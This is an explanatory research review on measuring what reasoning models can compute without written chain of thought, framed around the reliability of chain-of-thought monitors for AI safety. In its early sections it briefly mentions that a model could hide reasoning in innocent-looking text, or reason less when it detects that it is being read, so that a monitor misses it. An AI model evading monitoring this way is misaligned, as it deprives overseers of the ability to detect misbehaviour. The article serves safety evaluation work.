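# Suppressing hidden reasoning when testing reasoning models for immediate answers

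## What an immediate-answer test measures and where reasoning can enter

An immediate-answer test requires a language model to answer a question without writing any reasoning first. For example, a tester asks for 17 × 24 + 9 and accepts only the number. Researchers use these tests to find out how much of a problem a model can work through inside the network, where nobody can read the steps. The tests are hard to run properly because developers now train their most capable models to reason at length before answering, and these models often reason even when a tester tells them not to, sometimes in a channel the tester cannot see.

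### Tokens, forward passes and written reasoning

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, word fragments and special characters (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). It generates them one at a time. For each new token, the network runs once over the whole text so far, in what is called a forward pass. The text passes through a fixed stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer below, and the top of the stack produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software uses these scores to pick a token, adds it to the end of the text and starts the next pass.

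The stack's fixed height limits how many operations can follow one another within a pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) expresses this limit as the longest chain of simple operations, each on at most two numbers, that a model can carry out between one readable token and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google, the paper gives an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens, or 11,662 at the model's maximum length. An operation here is something like a single addition, far smaller than a step in an argument, so the total gives little idea of how much reasoning fits into a pass. The formula does show that doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the bound, so a longer prompt gives the network more work to do in parallel but hardly any more room for steps that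 depend on one another.

A model can get past the limit that its layers set on a single pass by writing down intermediate results. Information moves from lower layers to higher ones and forward to later tokens, but it can return to the lower layers only as a written token. Once the model has written a result, the next pass takes it in at the lowest layer and can use every layer to work on it. For this reason, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare written steps to working memory. The intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought. Ordinary language models will write some when a user asks them to think step by step. A reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards good final answers.

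### Why anyone wants the answer alone

Some researchers want models to write less reasoning to save time and money. AI safety researchers are interested in what models can do without written reasoning because it affects how well they can be monitored. Korbak and colleagues, some forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argue for chain-of-thought monitors, automated systems that read a model's reasoning and flag signs of intended misbehaviour. Such a monitor can work either because the model needs to write down its reasoning to do a task or because it merely tends to. The tendency might fade, for instance if training penalises long reasoning or if the model detects that someone is reading it. The need is less likely to fade, but it exists only for tasks that are too hard for the model to do without writing down its reasoning.

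That limit has to be found empirically, and Korbak and colleagues call for tests of it, including tests of what a model can do in a single forward pass. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) likewise says that for any safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) that relies on monitoring, someone must establish that the model cannot cause a catastrophe through single forward passes alone.

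So a model's ability to do tasks without writing out its reasoning sets only a loose bound on what a monitor could miss. If the model can do a task this way, its chain of thought may contain nothing for the monitor to find. The model has to write out some reasoning for tasks it can't do this way, but Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the incriminating part might still be absent, and that some harmful acts may need little reasoning.

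A measured value is even less exact. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff ("CoT" is short for chain of thought), puts the limit for a leading model at questions that take a person about three minutes, and calls this estimate a lower bound. Forced short answers are unfamiliar to reasoning models and may depress their scores, and a model could also learn to encode reasoning in innocent-looking text. These are fair reasons to call the estimate a lower bound, but the label holds only if the model wrote down no reasoning during the test. If it wrote down a few steps and the tester failed to notice, its score would be inflated, and the estimate could as easily be above the true silent ability as below it.

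### One sum, worked in three places

A commercial reasoning model can work on a problem in a hidden channel, in the visible reply, or inside its forward passes. An immediate-answer test is meant to measure only the work inside the forward passes.

The hidden channel holds a chain of thought that the provider keeps separate from the answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide, reasoning tokens are not visible through the API, the interface through which other programs use the model, although customers pay for them as output. Anthropic's documentation describes thinking as already on in Claude 5 and later models, with its text hidden unless the developer asks for it; for the earlier Claude 4 models, Anthropic returned a summary. Google's Gemini models return an encrypted signature with every thought step and a readable summary that may be empty. The network generates hidden tokens one forward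 pass at a time, like any others, and can use each one in computing the next. Hidden reasoning can also occur partway through a response. According to OpenAI's guide, some of its models write visible tokens before and between stretches of thinking.

Reasoning can also leak into the visible reply, even though the test forbids it. The tester can at least read this leaked reasoning.

That leaves latent computation, which happens inside forward passes and never becomes a token. There is good evidence that it can run to several steps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic describe a method for reading off, layer by layer, which words a model's internal state disposes it to output. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly answered with 49. The top reading was 21 about 70 per cent of the way up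 the network, then 42, and then 49 in the final layers. Overwriting the internal state showed that these same depths mattered for the answer.

However, a model's latent work need not follow the route a person would take. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found an internal representation of "Texas" on the way to "Austin". When they replaced it with "California", the model answered "Sacramento". They also found shortcut reasoning alongside this two-step route. A correct answer therefore doesn't show how the model reached it.

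In 17 × 24 + 9, the product is 408 and the answer is 417. Three runs of a model on this problem might go as follows.

| Run | Hidden channel | Visible reply | Where the model wrote 408 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | empty | 417 | nowhere |
| B | empty | 408 + 9 = 417 | in the reply |
| C | 17 × 24 = 408, plus 9 is 417 | 417 | in the hidden channel |

In run A, any work the model did took place inside the forward passes. It may have computed 408 as an intermediate step, or computed 17 × 25 and adjusted the result downwards.

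In run B, the model writes 408 before it writes 417, so it only has to add 9 to a number already in the text. A hurried tester might miss this because the reply is only a few tokens longer. The run shows that the model can multiply 17 by 24 with no written steps and that it can add 9 to a number in front of it. It doesn't show whether the model can do both before writing anything, which is what the test was meant to find out.

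Run C has the same fault, but in hidden reasoning that the tester cannot see. Its visible reply is "417", identical to run A's, so a person, a program that searches for equations, or a second language model acting as judge cannot distinguish the two runs from that text alone. The tester needs evidence from outside the text, such as the provider's count of reasoning tokens, or a control that disables hidden reasoning before the run begins.

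### The strict condition and its weaker substitutes

Run A is the only run in which no token the model generated before the answer can carry an intermediate result. This is the strict condition for an immediate-answer test, and it applies to both hidden and visible tokens.

A tester who wants to be strict should reject a chatty lead-in even when it looks empty. Suppose a reply opens with "Let me think about this" and then gives 417. The opening contains no readable steps, but the model chose those words, and a different choice might have gone with a different answer. The model may also have been working on the problem during the forward passes that produced them. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude is told to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying out a sentence about a painting. The copied text contains no arithmetic, but "nine" and then "seven" appear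 in the model's internal state.

Fixed text supplied by the tester, such as "Answer:" before every answer, cannot hold the result of any particular sum, but it can still change how well the model performs. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, placed the numbers from 1 to 100 before each answer. Claude Opus 4.5 gained about 11 percentage points on nested arithmetic and 10 on four-digit multiplication, while the open-weight model Qwen3-235B gained nothing from this. Extra computation is probably only part of the explanation, because in one experiment with Qwen3-235B, a gain from filler remained even when the researchers blocked attention from the filler to the question. A test with such filler meets the strict condition, since the text contains nothing about the sum, but its score is not comparable with that of a test without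 filler, and the tester has to report the filler.

Much published work settles for less. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, a study of models under orders not to think, find three common stand-ins for "no thinking":

- The tester has turned the thinking switch off, or has told the model not to reason.
- The API returned no separate block of reasoning.
- The reply is short.

Run B can meet all of these conditions. The switch may have been off, nothing came back in a separate block, and the reply is a single short equation. If the API withholds the hidden text, Run C fails only on the switch, so a tester who checks only what comes back will pass it. A longer reply, meanwhile, may contain no reasoning. Lei and colleagues give six replies to "42+79=?" that all end in the same sum. One is the bare answer, two contain reasoning, and three pad the answer with generic talk or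 a relevant remark that contains no inference. Sorting the six by length would not separate the reasoning from the padding.

They propose better measures for the visible reply, including the Empty-Thinking Rate (how often the model gives the answer and no other substantive text) and the Explicit Inference Rate (how often the visible text contains a reasoning step). They state that they make no claim about latent computation. Run C would get a perfect score on either measure, because both describe only the visible text.

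Some authors use the term even more loosely. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) introduces a prompting method called NoThinking, which skips the explicit thinking stage and then lets the model write its solution. The method saves tokens, so comparing it with full thinking is useful when cost matters. But a written solution can contain any number of intermediate results, so the accuracy figures don't show what the model can do without writing out its reasoning.

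Even under the strict condition, the length of the answer matters. Some models encode 417 as one token, and others split it into digits. With separate digits, the answer takes three forward passes. The first must produce the 4. The second takes that 4 as input and can use every layer again to compute the 1, and the third does the same for the 7. The condition still holds because the digits are parts of the answer and no intermediate result precedes them, but the score no longer describes a single pass.

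A long answer can itself contain reasoning, even when hidden reasoning is suppressed. A program can define a quantity in its second line and use it in its tenth, and a written explanation can build on its own first sentence. The test suite of Ward and colleagues includes single-token answers, longer texts and multi-turn tasks, all under the heading "no-CoT". Their trend over time stays roughly the same whether or not they include the longer tasks, but a multi-turn score still does not measure a single forward pass. To measure that, a tester needs questions that allow only single-token answers, such as yes or no, or the letter of an option.

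## Why telling the model not to think fails

The simplest control is a sentence in the prompt that tells the model to answer without reasoning. It works with any API at no extra cost, but reasoning models often still reason. In *Thought Manipulation*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) told QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, to reach its answer quickly "without showing step-by-step reasoning". On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, its average output fell from 1,791 tokens to 665. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, it fell only from 13,661 to 10,897, and on coding tasks from 6,840 to 6,518. Even on GSM8K, where each answer is a single number, the model wrote hundreds of tokens that are not allowed in an immediate-answer test.

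Testers need some idea of why the instruction fails, because the remedy depends on the cause. If the model misunderstands the instruction, clearer wording may help. If it reasons out of a habit learned in training, clearer wording will help much less. If it can solve a question only by writing out its reasoning, no control will make it answer correctly without that reasoning.

### A habit from training

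In rough outline, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has the model write many attempts at a problem, uses a program to check the final answers, and makes the successful attempts more likely. On hard problems, successful attempts tend to contain long reasoning, so long reasoning becomes more likely too. The reward depends only on the final answer, so an attempt is not penalized for ignoring an instruction about how to reason.

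Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, suggest that this kind of training explains the failures to follow instructions that they measured, but they did not test the idea directly. A direct test would compare two copies of a model, one of them trained with a penalty for ignoring such instructions. In their closest experiment, they edited 238 of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning traces to follow the instructions, then trained the model on them. Its reasoning then followed instructions 27 per cent of the time, up from 11. A further 715 examples raised this to 44 per cent, though accuracy dropped from 77 per cent to 68. The model can therefore learn to follow such instructions, which fits the idea that its original training neglected them, but the experiment does not show whether reinforcement learning caused the failures.

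Whether a model resumes thinking may depend on how it was trained. Some reasoning models are "distilled", meaning they learned by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, without rewards. Liu and colleagues placed a short plan from another model inside the thinking block, closed the block, and counted how often the reasoning model went on to close a thinking block of its own. Over 100 GSM8K problems, QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, did so between 38 and 89 times, depending on which model had written the plan, while two distilled models never did. On 100 harder problems, the counts were 89 to 171 for QwQ-32B (it sometimes closed more than one block per reply) and at most 3 for the distilled models.

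Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, generalise this into a rule that models trained by reinforcement learning often reason even when told to skip to the answer, while models trained by imitation comply. That seems too strong. In one of the two studies they cite, Liu and colleagues drew the contrast from closed thinking blocks, not from a plain instruction. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2026) reports that both kinds of training often make models worse at following instructions, especially as outputs grow longer. One of the six models that failed to follow instructions in ReasonIF was distilled. There is fairly good evidence that training builds the habit, but much less that reinforcement learning in particular does.

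### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Kwon and colleagues gave six open-weight reasoning models 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense. Each question came with one rule about the reasoning: use a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, write in JSON (a structured data format), write in capitals, or avoid commas. On average, the models followed the rule in 15.6 per cent of their reasoning traces, compared with 57.3 per cent of their visible responses when the same rules applied there. No model ever followed the JSON or capitals rule in its reasoning, but DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the language requested.

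These figures show that users have little control over hidden reasoning, but they do not measure the effect of banning it. None of the six rules forbids reasoning, and every prompt also told the model to think step by step. The word limit comes closest to a ban, but about a fifth of GPT-OSS-120B's unrestricted traces were already short enough to meet it.

One example bears on the suggestion that the thinking channel opens before the instruction has any effect. When asked for 10 + 5 and told to reason in fewer than five words, DeepSeek-R1 began its reasoning by restating the rule, which put it over the limit before it got to the sum. The restatement shows that the model had processed the instruction, but the instruction did not keep the channel closed.

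With some open-weight models, an instruction cannot prevent the thinking block from opening. The template in which Liu and colleagues normally ran their models ends with the marker that opens this block, so the model's first token is already inside it. An instruction can still influence what the model writes there and how soon it closes the block. Commercial models may work the same way, but this is conjecture because providers seldom publish their templates. Some of Anthropic's models can choose whether to think. According to *Troubleshooting thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude in "adaptive" mode skips thinking on requests it judges simple, and developers can use the prompt to steer how often it thinks. An instruction might well have an effect there before any hidden reasoning begins, but a tester needs to know that a particular answer came without reasoning,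 and making thinking less frequent doesn't establish that.

Models may also follow instructions less closely once they have begun reasoning. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) compares 15 models and finds that reasoning first can make them worse at following instructions. Its visualisations of attention, the mechanism through which a network draws on earlier tokens, show less attention to the instruction's constraints when the model reasons before it responds. This is a correlation and concerns instructions in general, but it could plausibly explain why a ban on thinking at the top of the prompt might become less effective after a few hundred tokens.

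Kwon and colleagues slightly improved compliance by telling models that their previous reasoning had broken the rule and letting them try again. Compliance rose by 16.6 percentage points on average but stayed below 45 per cent for every model. Part of the gain came from reasoning that was shorter on the second attempt and so met the word limit. An immediate-answer test can't use this method because the retry prompt contained the earlier reasoning, which the model could use when answering.

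### "No reasoning" read as "no explanation"

A model might also take "without any reasoning" to apply only to the answer the user sees. People often mean such phrases that way. Someone who asks a colleague for "just the number, no working" doesn't mind if the colleague works it out on a notepad.

Lei and colleagues asked GPT what "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning" means. It replied that one should provide only the final result and not show the steps that led to it. Lei and colleagues take this as confirmation that the instruction clearly calls for a bare answer, which is all they need to study visible text. But a model that thought hidden reasoning was still allowed would also say "do not show". Liu and colleagues' wording, "without showing", literally forbids only showing the reasoning.

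This remains conjecture, because it rests on one exchange and a model's explanation of an instruction is weak evidence of how it acts on that instruction. There is also some evidence against it as a main cause. When Kwon and colleagues rewrote their prompt for three models to define reasoning as everything between the thinking tags, compliance did not change noticeably. A misreading of this kind could also only explain reasoning in the hidden channel, but testers often find reasoning in the visible reply too.

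### The strict instruction with thinking already off

Lei and colleagues ran the most direct test of instructions against visible reasoning. They used six models: three sizes of Qwen3 (4B, 32B and 235B), DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash. They compared six modes, which differ only in the thinking switch and a few added words. The questions came from two benchmarks for each kind of answer: BoolQ and StrategyQA for yes or no, MMLU and MMLU-Pro for multiple choice, and GSM8K and MATH (competition problems) for open-ended answers. The two smaller Qwen models answered every question, and the other four models answered 5,687 per mode.

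| Mode | Thinking switch | What the researchers added |
|---|---|---|
| Think-on | on | nothing |
| Think-off | off | nothing |
| Step by step | off | "Think step by step." |
| Soft | off | "A very short lead-in is allowed, but do not explain." |
| Strict | off | "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." |
| Prefix | off | a prefilled opening, "The answer is", followed by an open answer box |

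The last mode used only the Qwen and DeepSeek models, because the researchers could not confirm that the other two accept a prefilled reply.

Comparing think-off with strict isolates the effect of the instruction. Across all six models, the Explicit Inference Rate (EIR) fell from 5.15 to 0.12 per cent on yes/no questions, from 45.57 to 5.39 per cent on multiple choice, and from 99.69 to 62.00 per cent on open-ended questions. The instruction almost eliminates visible reasoning on yes/no questions but leaves it in most replies to open-ended ones, where the model has to produce the answer itself.

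In one example, the task is to find the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. Under the strict instruction, Qwen3-32B replied with only "yes" when the prompt proposed 50 as the answer, and with only a letter when the prompt offered four options. But when asked the open question, it wrote out its working in the visible reply, where it called the width x, applied Pythagoras's theorem, solved for x and multiplied the sides.

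The 62 per cent figure combines very different rates for individual models. Qwen3-4B still wrote visible reasoning in 97.78 per cent of its open-ended replies and Qwen3-235B in 98.90 per cent, against 56.73 per cent for Qwen3-32B. The two smaller Qwen models weigh more heavily in the total because they answered many more questions. The published counts give a combined rate of only about 18 per cent for DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini. Testers should not assume that the overall figure applies to another model. Model size is no guide either, since the largest Qwen model had the highest rate of the three.

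Telling a model to think works much better than telling it not to. With thinking off, Qwen3-4B gave a bare answer to 98.1 per cent of BoolQ questions, and adding "Think step by step" cut this to 2.3 per cent. Only GPT-5.4 still gave bare answers to most yes/no and multiple-choice questions.

### Questions that need written steps

Lei and colleagues also report that the strict instruction lowered accuracy on open-ended questions by an average of about 15 percentage points across the five models whose thinking the switch turns off completely. Hardly any of the five had a change close to that average. The table shows each model's Empty-Thinking Rate (ETR) under the strict instruction and its change in accuracy from think-off, in percentage points.

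| Model | GSM8K: ETR | GSM8K: accuracy | MATH: ETR | MATH: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | +0.1 | 2.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | −49.0 | 26.8% | −6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | +0.9 | 1.2% | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | −25.1 | 60.9% | −16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −22.7 | 99.8% | −28.5 |

The models that obeyed the instruction lost accuracy, while the two that ignored it did not. Lei and colleagues call this a trade-off, which is right from a user's point of view. For someone running an immediate-answer test, the loss is the result of interest because it indicates how much the written steps had been contributing. Unchanged accuracy on hard arithmetic is a reason to suspect that the model ignored the instruction.

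The multiple-choice results suggest that the instruction does not simply make models worse at everything, as it might if bare answers were unfamiliar to them. With thinking off, Qwen3-4B nearly always wrote something besides the answer in both formal logic and professional law. Under the strict instruction, it gave only the answer to every question. Its accuracy fell from 73.0 per cent to 58.7 in formal logic, but only from 46.9 to 46.2 in law. The extra text had made little difference to its answers in law, but it seems to have helped the model work out the answers in logic.

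There is good evidence that some questions need written steps, but it is less certain that this need makes models disobey. Several findings suggest that it does. Under the strict instruction, Qwen3-4B gave a bare answer to every sociology question but to only 37.4 per cent of those in high-school mathematics, although both came with four options. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the problems on which QwQ-32B reopened its reasoning were harder on average than the others, at 3.58 against 2.96 on a five-point scale. In ReasonIF, all six models followed rules about their reasoning less often on the question sets where they were less accurate, though five sets per model is weak evidence. However, Qwen3-4B obeyed perfectly in formal logic and lost accuracy as a result, so a model can leave out the steps even on questions where it needs them. Difficulty may make disobedience more likely,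 but how a given model responds to it must depend on training.

Gemini-3-Flash is an exception. Its lowest setting, "minimal", does not fully turn thinking off, and its ETR was zero on every benchmark, probably because Lei and colleagues count a provider's signals of hidden reasoning against a reply. The strict instruction raised its accuracy by 22 points on MMLU-Pro and by 11 to 13 on the two mathematics sets. The model may have moved its reasoning out of sight, or the instruction may just have produced more replies with a readable answer in the required box. We can't tell which from the published figures, so these runs can't serve as evidence of what Gemini can do silently.

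### When the rule makes leakage worse

Anthropic warns that when thinking is disabled on Claude Opus 5, the visible reply occasionally contains internal tags, such as the ones that mark off thinking. System-prompt rules that tell the model not to think or reason make this worse. The model also sometimes writes a tool call (a request to run an external program, such as a search) into its text, where it never runs. Both problems happen mostly in work that relies heavily on tools.

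Anthropic doesn't say how often this happens or how much reasoning appears along with the tags, and it mostly sees the problem in conditions far from a short question with no tools. Still, a cautious tester would naturally turn thinking off and also forbid reasoning in the system prompt, and on this model the ban partly undoes the effect of turning thinking off. Anthropic's main advice is to turn thinking back on at a lower effort level, which would defeat an immediate-answer test. For developers who must keep thinking off, it suggests changing the prompt. A tester can at least remove the ban from the system prompt, describe the wanted output instead ("reply with one letter"), and search every reply for stray tags. The tester would need a pilot run to check whether describing the output avoids the problem.

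### What instructions can still do

Instructions are most useful once another control has blocked hidden reasoning. With thinking off, the strict instruction brought the ETR on yes/no questions to at least 99.9 per cent in all five models that allow thinking to be fully disabled. On MMLU, the ETR ranged from 90.4 to 100 per cent. On the harder MMLU-Pro, it was at least 99 per cent for Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4 but only 54.2 per cent for Qwen3-235B. Lei and colleagues tested single questions in English and leave open whether the results hold in other languages, in code, or in conversations of several turns.

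The soft instruction permits a short lead-in, and the Qwen models nearly always wrote one, so it is unsuitable for a test that allows nothing before the answer. Yet it sometimes suppressed more of the working than the strict instruction did. On MATH, Qwen3-32B scored 72.3 per cent with thinking off, 66.1 under the strict instruction and only 36.9 under the soft one. The text before its answers was also much less related to the question under the soft instruction, scoring 0.31 on the researchers' similarity measure against 0.63 under the strict one. For this model, "do not explain" apparently worked better than "without any reasoning", at least on hard mathematics. On GSM8K, the strict instruction reduced both accuracy and related text more than the soft one did. Because no wording is best even for a single model, a tester should try several on a small sample and, rather than comparing accuracy,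 choose the one that produces the most replies containing only the answer.

Putting the opening of the answer in the user's message does little to suppress reasoning. When Lei and colleagues ended the message with an answer template instead of the strict instruction, almost all open-ended replies contained reasoning again. On MMLU, the ETR of Qwen3-235B was only 7.3 per cent with the template, compared with 32.3 per cent with no addition and 90.4 per cent with the strict instruction. Unlike with a true prefill, the model treats the template as part of the request and starts a new reply.

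The answer space has a much larger effect than details of layout. Multiple-choice and yes/no questions are easier to answer without visible steps, and this held when Lei and colleagues rewrote the same questions in different forms. Under the strict instruction, changing the option labels from letters to numbers made almost no difference, with Qwen3-4B's ETR going from 97.0 to 96.8 per cent.

Testers often add a few solved examples to the prompt, each a question followed directly by its answer. This is sensible because the examples show the required format without mentioning thinking. But neither the six modes in Lei and colleagues' study nor the prompts in ReasonIF include such examples, so neither study shows how much they improve compliance. The examples must not include any working. They may also help the model with the task, so a tester comparing two conditions should use the same examples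 in both.

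## Turning the thinking mode off

A thinking switch changes the text the model has to continue, so it does not depend on the model obeying a request. With an open-weight model, a tester can see exactly what the switch does. The whole network still runs, but the software ends the prompt with a few tokens that mark the thinking as over before the model writes anything.

### What the switch inserts

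A small program called a chat template joins the messages of a conversation into one text and puts markers between them. In Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, the switch is a template setting named "enable_thinking". If a tester turns it off and asks for 17 × 24 + 9, the model receives this sequence:

1. a marker that opens the user's turn
2. the question
3. a marker that closes the user's turn
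4. a marker that opens the model's turn
5. a marker that opens the thinking block
6. an empty line
7. a marker that closes the thinking block
8. another empty line

The model generates its first token after all of this. When the setting is on, the text stops after the fourth item, and the model opens the thinking block itself and starts to reason.

The empty block replaces the hidden reasoning but doesn't limit what follows, so the model can still write "408 + 9 = 417" in the visible reply. A tester who runs the model locally should print the formatted prompt before the test to check that it contains the block, because many templates silently ignore settings they don't recognise.

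### How one model learns two modes

The empty block works on Qwen3 because its training included many like it. Alibaba's researchers first trained the larger Qwen3 models to reason at length, then trained them further on a mixture of examples, some with a filled thinking block before the reply and others with an empty one, so the models learned to follow an empty block with an ordinary reply.

However, the training examples with empty blocks included mathematics problems, and ordinary replies to these usually show the working. Such training doesn't teach a model to stop at the bare number, which is probably why so much visible reasoning remains when thinking is off.

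Models that have both modes in one set of weights are called hybrids, and they make comparisons easier. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, a study of how models weigh conflicting sources, ran three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. They left OLMo 3.1 out of this comparison because its thinking and non-thinking versions have separate weights, so a difference between them could come from training as easily as from the thinking. Even with a hybrid, the thinking may not be the only thing that changes. Pradhan and Goley ran Qwen3-32B at a temperature of 0.6 with thinking and 0.7 without. (Temperature sets how much chance enters into the choice of each token.)

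Other training methods let the model choose the mode. *AdaptThink* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to think. Like Claude's adaptive mode, this saves tokens but does not keep the mode fixed for testing.

### Why low effort is not off

An effort setting controls how much the model reasons but normally leaves the thinking channel open. In OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, a line in the prompt sets the effort to low, medium or high, and the models have learned to adjust the length of their reasoning to match. At the low level, the amount of reasoning still varies from one question to the next, and a model can write down a number such as 408 in only a handful of hidden tokens.

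Some effort scales include an off setting. Lei and colleagues used "none" to turn off GPT-5.4's thinking, but Gemini-3-Flash goes no lower than "minimal". Testers have to check what the lowest level does on each model, because its name may not make this clear.

### A block that says thinking is finished

If a model has no off mode, a tester can still close the thinking block before the model writes in it. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* calls this method NoThinking and tests it on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which normally thinks before every answer. The researchers filled the block with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", closed it, and let the model continue. *AdaptThink* simplifies the method by forcing the closing marker as the model's first token, which leaves the block empty.

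This model normally explores the problem inside the thinking block, with false starts and checks, then writes a step-by-step solution and gives the final answer. Closing the block shortens the output by removing the exploration, but the model still writes the solution. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* reports that NoThinking used 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens than full thinking, but it saved few tokens on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

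In the paper's best-known comparison, on the American mathematics competition AMC 2023, NoThinking scored 51.3 and full thinking scored 28.9 when both were limited to about 700 tokens. At the limit, the researchers forced the model to give its final answer. In full thinking mode, the model would often still have been exploring at that point, whereas under NoThinking it had spent its tokens on a solution.

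On harder problems, the visible output that remains can be very long. In *When to Continue Thinking*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) gave a similar sentence to a distilled 7-billion-parameter model that had also been trained with reinforcement learning. Its average output on GSM8K fell from 1,732 tokens to 260, but on the AIME it still averaged 3,546 tokens, down from 12,328.

The shorter text may also carry more reasoning per token. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. With thinking off, the model's outputs were shorter, but its internal state changed more from one step to the next. The paper suggests that the model had compressed its reasoning into fewer tokens. Other explanations are possible, since a large change of state is not in itself evidence of reasoning.

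### Resumed thinking

Sometimes a model goes back to exploring the problem after the thinking block has closed. It may then write a new closing marker, as QwQ-32B often did in Liu and colleagues' experiments, or it may reason in its reply and then answer without writing another marker.

A program that searches for a second closing marker will miss any resumed reasoning that ends without one, so a person or another model has to read the replies to find it. *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?* (2025) examines how three reasoning models respond to a prompt for an immediate answer. GPT-4.1 sorted the replies by whether the reasoning model had gone on thinking, then the researchers checked the ambiguous ones by hand.

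Zhang and colleagues measured how often thinking resumed after a NoThinking sentence. The rate was 9.4 per cent on MATH500, the easiest of their four benchmarks, 19.7 per cent on OlympiadBench, 22.2 per cent on AMC 2023, and 42.6 per cent on AIME 2024, the hardest.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments used distilled models, which seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that such models almost never closed a second thinking block. This is probably because Liu and colleagues counted closing markers, whereas Zhang and colleagues looked for replies in which the reasoning continued. A distilled model that writes no second closing marker may therefore still be reasoning. The blocks also held different text, a plan from another model in one study and a single sentence in the other.

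Resumed thinking can account for a large part of a score. Zhang and colleagues gave the model 256 attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. On average, the model solved 86.4 per cent of problems with full thinking and 84.98 per cent with the NoThinking sentence. When the researchers excluded replies in which thinking had resumed, the NoThinking score fell to 74.98 per cent on average, and on AIME 2024 it fell from 73.33 to 46.66 per cent. Part of this drop may have occurred because excluding replies left fewer attempts, especially at the hardest problems. The researchers could have estimated this effect by discarding the same number of replies at random.

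Training can make models much more selective about when they resume thinking. Zhang and colleagues then trained their models with the sentence in place, rewarding correct answers and penalising length only once accuracy had reached a threshold. The 7-billion-parameter model then resumed thinking on 81.5 per cent of AIME problems and 0.3 per cent of GSM8K problems. Users would want this, but a tester using this one setting would get an average that mixes immediate answers to easy questions with reasoned answers to hard ones.

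### What hybrids write with thinking off

Lei and colleagues tested six models in think-off mode with no added instruction against reasoning. On yes/no questions, most of the models gave only the answer in roughly 80 to 100 per cent of replies. This share, the Empty-Thinking Rate (ETR), ranged from near zero to 95 per cent across models on multiple choice and was near zero for every model on open-ended questions. For the Qwen3 models, it also varied considerably between benchmarks with the same kind of answer.

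| Benchmark | Answer space | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | yes/no | 98.1% | 100% | 98.4% |
| StrategyQA | yes/no | 92.3% | 100% | 68.9% |
| MMLU | multiple choice | 52.2% | 79.2% | 32.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | multiple choice | 33.6% | 38.0% | 16.8% |
| GSM8K | open-ended | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MATH | open-ended | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A low rate of bare answers does not always mean that the model reasoned. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave a bare answer to 2.2 per cent of MMLU's social-science questions, but the judge found explicit reasoning in only 69.2 per cent of a sample of its replies. Many of the other replies contained extra text but no inference, such as a restatement of the relevant fact.

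Qwen3-32B scored 72.3 per cent on MATH with thinking off and only 59.1 per cent with it on. The token limit, rather than thinking itself, probably explains the lower score. The researchers limited replies to 4,096 tokens with thinking on, and long reasoning about competition problems would often have exceeded that. The score with thinking off doesn't measure latent computation, because none of those replies was a bare answer.

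### Calculation and recall

How often a model gives a bare answer depends on the subject, even when the question format stays the same. Every MMLU question has four options, but Qwen3-32B gave a bare answer to 95.5 per cent of humanities questions, 87.7 per cent of social-science questions and only 36.4 per cent of questions in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). The other three models that Lei and colleagues compared by subject also had their lowest rates in STEM. All four were most accurate in STEM, so low accuracy cannot explain the extra text. Writing out the working may partly explain the high accuracy, since the strict instruction lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 7.3 percentage points in STEM and only 0.3 in the humanities.

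The results for single subjects suggest that whether the model gives a bare answer depends mainly on whether the question calls for calculation or recall. Qwen3-32B gave a bare answer to 85.8 per cent of questions in high-school biology and to none in high-school mathematics or abstract algebra. In econometrics, which MMLU counts as a social science, the rate was 33.3 per cent. Even in elementary mathematics, where the model was right 97.6 per cent of the time, only 3.7 per cent of its replies were bare answers. A tester who discarded the replies with extra text would therefore keep most of the biology replies but none of the algebra ones.

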